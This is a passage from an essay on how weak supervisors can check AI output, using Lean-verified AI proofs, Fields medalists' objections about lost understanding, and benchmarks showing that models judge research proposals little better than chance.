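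This is close to an ideal case for a weak judge, because the answer was very hard to find but easy to check, even without an opponent arguing against it.

The Riemann hypothesis is a much harder case. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude, about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, compiled all the files, confirmed that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, ran every file through the kernel again, and ran everything the theorems depend on through an independent kernel. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all four checks had succeeded by the next day.

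Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, with help from several AI models. The second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to a main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. So mathematicians could be sure that the hypothesis was true before they had a complete explanation of why.

Mathematicians had understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, and the 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic produced in September 2026 follow an exposition from 1995, according to Buzzard's post *FLT* (2026). The Lean proof was still hard to check. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for the result until Anthropic lent him a much larger one.

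In the third case, mathematicians gained certainty and understanding at the same time. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is, roughly, that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in 2019 but retracted it because Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in Lemma 5.3, as Aaronson recorded in a note added to *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. In November 2026 Aaronson reported, in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!", that an AI system had found a new proof. The proof came with a Lean certificate, and human experts had also worked through and understood it.

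### The medalists' complaint

Many mathematicians are unhappy about knowing that a result is true without understanding why. On 11 September 2026, Scholze, Tao and 23 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI systems can solve major problems, but said that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which people would discuss and simplify until they could teach them to students. The medalists fear that a rapid supply of "true/false" verdicts will break this process. They also object to companies rushing to announce solutions without a proper write-up.

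In August Alpöge announced a solution to an old problem about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written".

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that these objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, spread over thousands of pages, was already more than any one person could fully absorb. He thinks interpreting what an AI system produces may take a "village" of mathematicians. This is a reasonable reply about what is possible, but the medalists doubt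 that mathematicians will have the time or the incentive to do this work.

The complaint matters less to a supervisor who only wants to know whether an answer is right. An engineer can use a theorem without knowing its proof. But the supervisor may want to use the reasoning on a slightly different problem, or ask what would happen if an assumption failed, and a verdict of "true" does not help with either.

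### Questions that nobody can formalise

Mathematicians can use Lean because they have already agreed on what their words mean. The judges in *Millis* had not agreed on what "garbage" means. A programmer could define the word in a few lines, and Lean would then settle whether a sealed bottle of clean water is garbage. But Judges Thomas and Bybee disagreed about that definition, so whoever wrote it would have decided the case.

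A proof checker could verify some parts of scientific evidence. In the Bendectin litigation it could have confirmed that the families' experts did their sums correctly when they recalculated the published data, but not that the recalculation was justified. Programmers are writing Lean libraries for statistics, cryptography and economic theory, so proof checkers can help with a growing range of questions. But Lean can only check that a formal economic theory's conclusions follow from its assumptions, and someone still has to decide whether real people behave as the theory assumes.

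Many questions AI supervisors care about are of this kind, such as whether a plan is safe or a line of research is worth pursuing. In "TASTE" (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the best model may have done little better than guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, the same month an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis. Two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

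A broader study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), found a similar weakness. It tested models on pairs of research ideas that scientists had rated. The best of the standard scoring models, which developers use to rate AI systems' answers during training, picked the more feasible idea 53% of the time, the one more likely to succeed 55%, and the more novel one 49%.

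The researchers then trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it chose the more feasible idea 62% of the time, the more probable one 67% and the more novel one 69%. The researchers conclude that some of what scientists call taste can be learned statistically, even if nobody can state it as a rule. Fish thought lawyers learned to judge in much the same way. But the scores only measure agreement with scientists, so they don't show whether the ideas scientists preferred turned out to be better.
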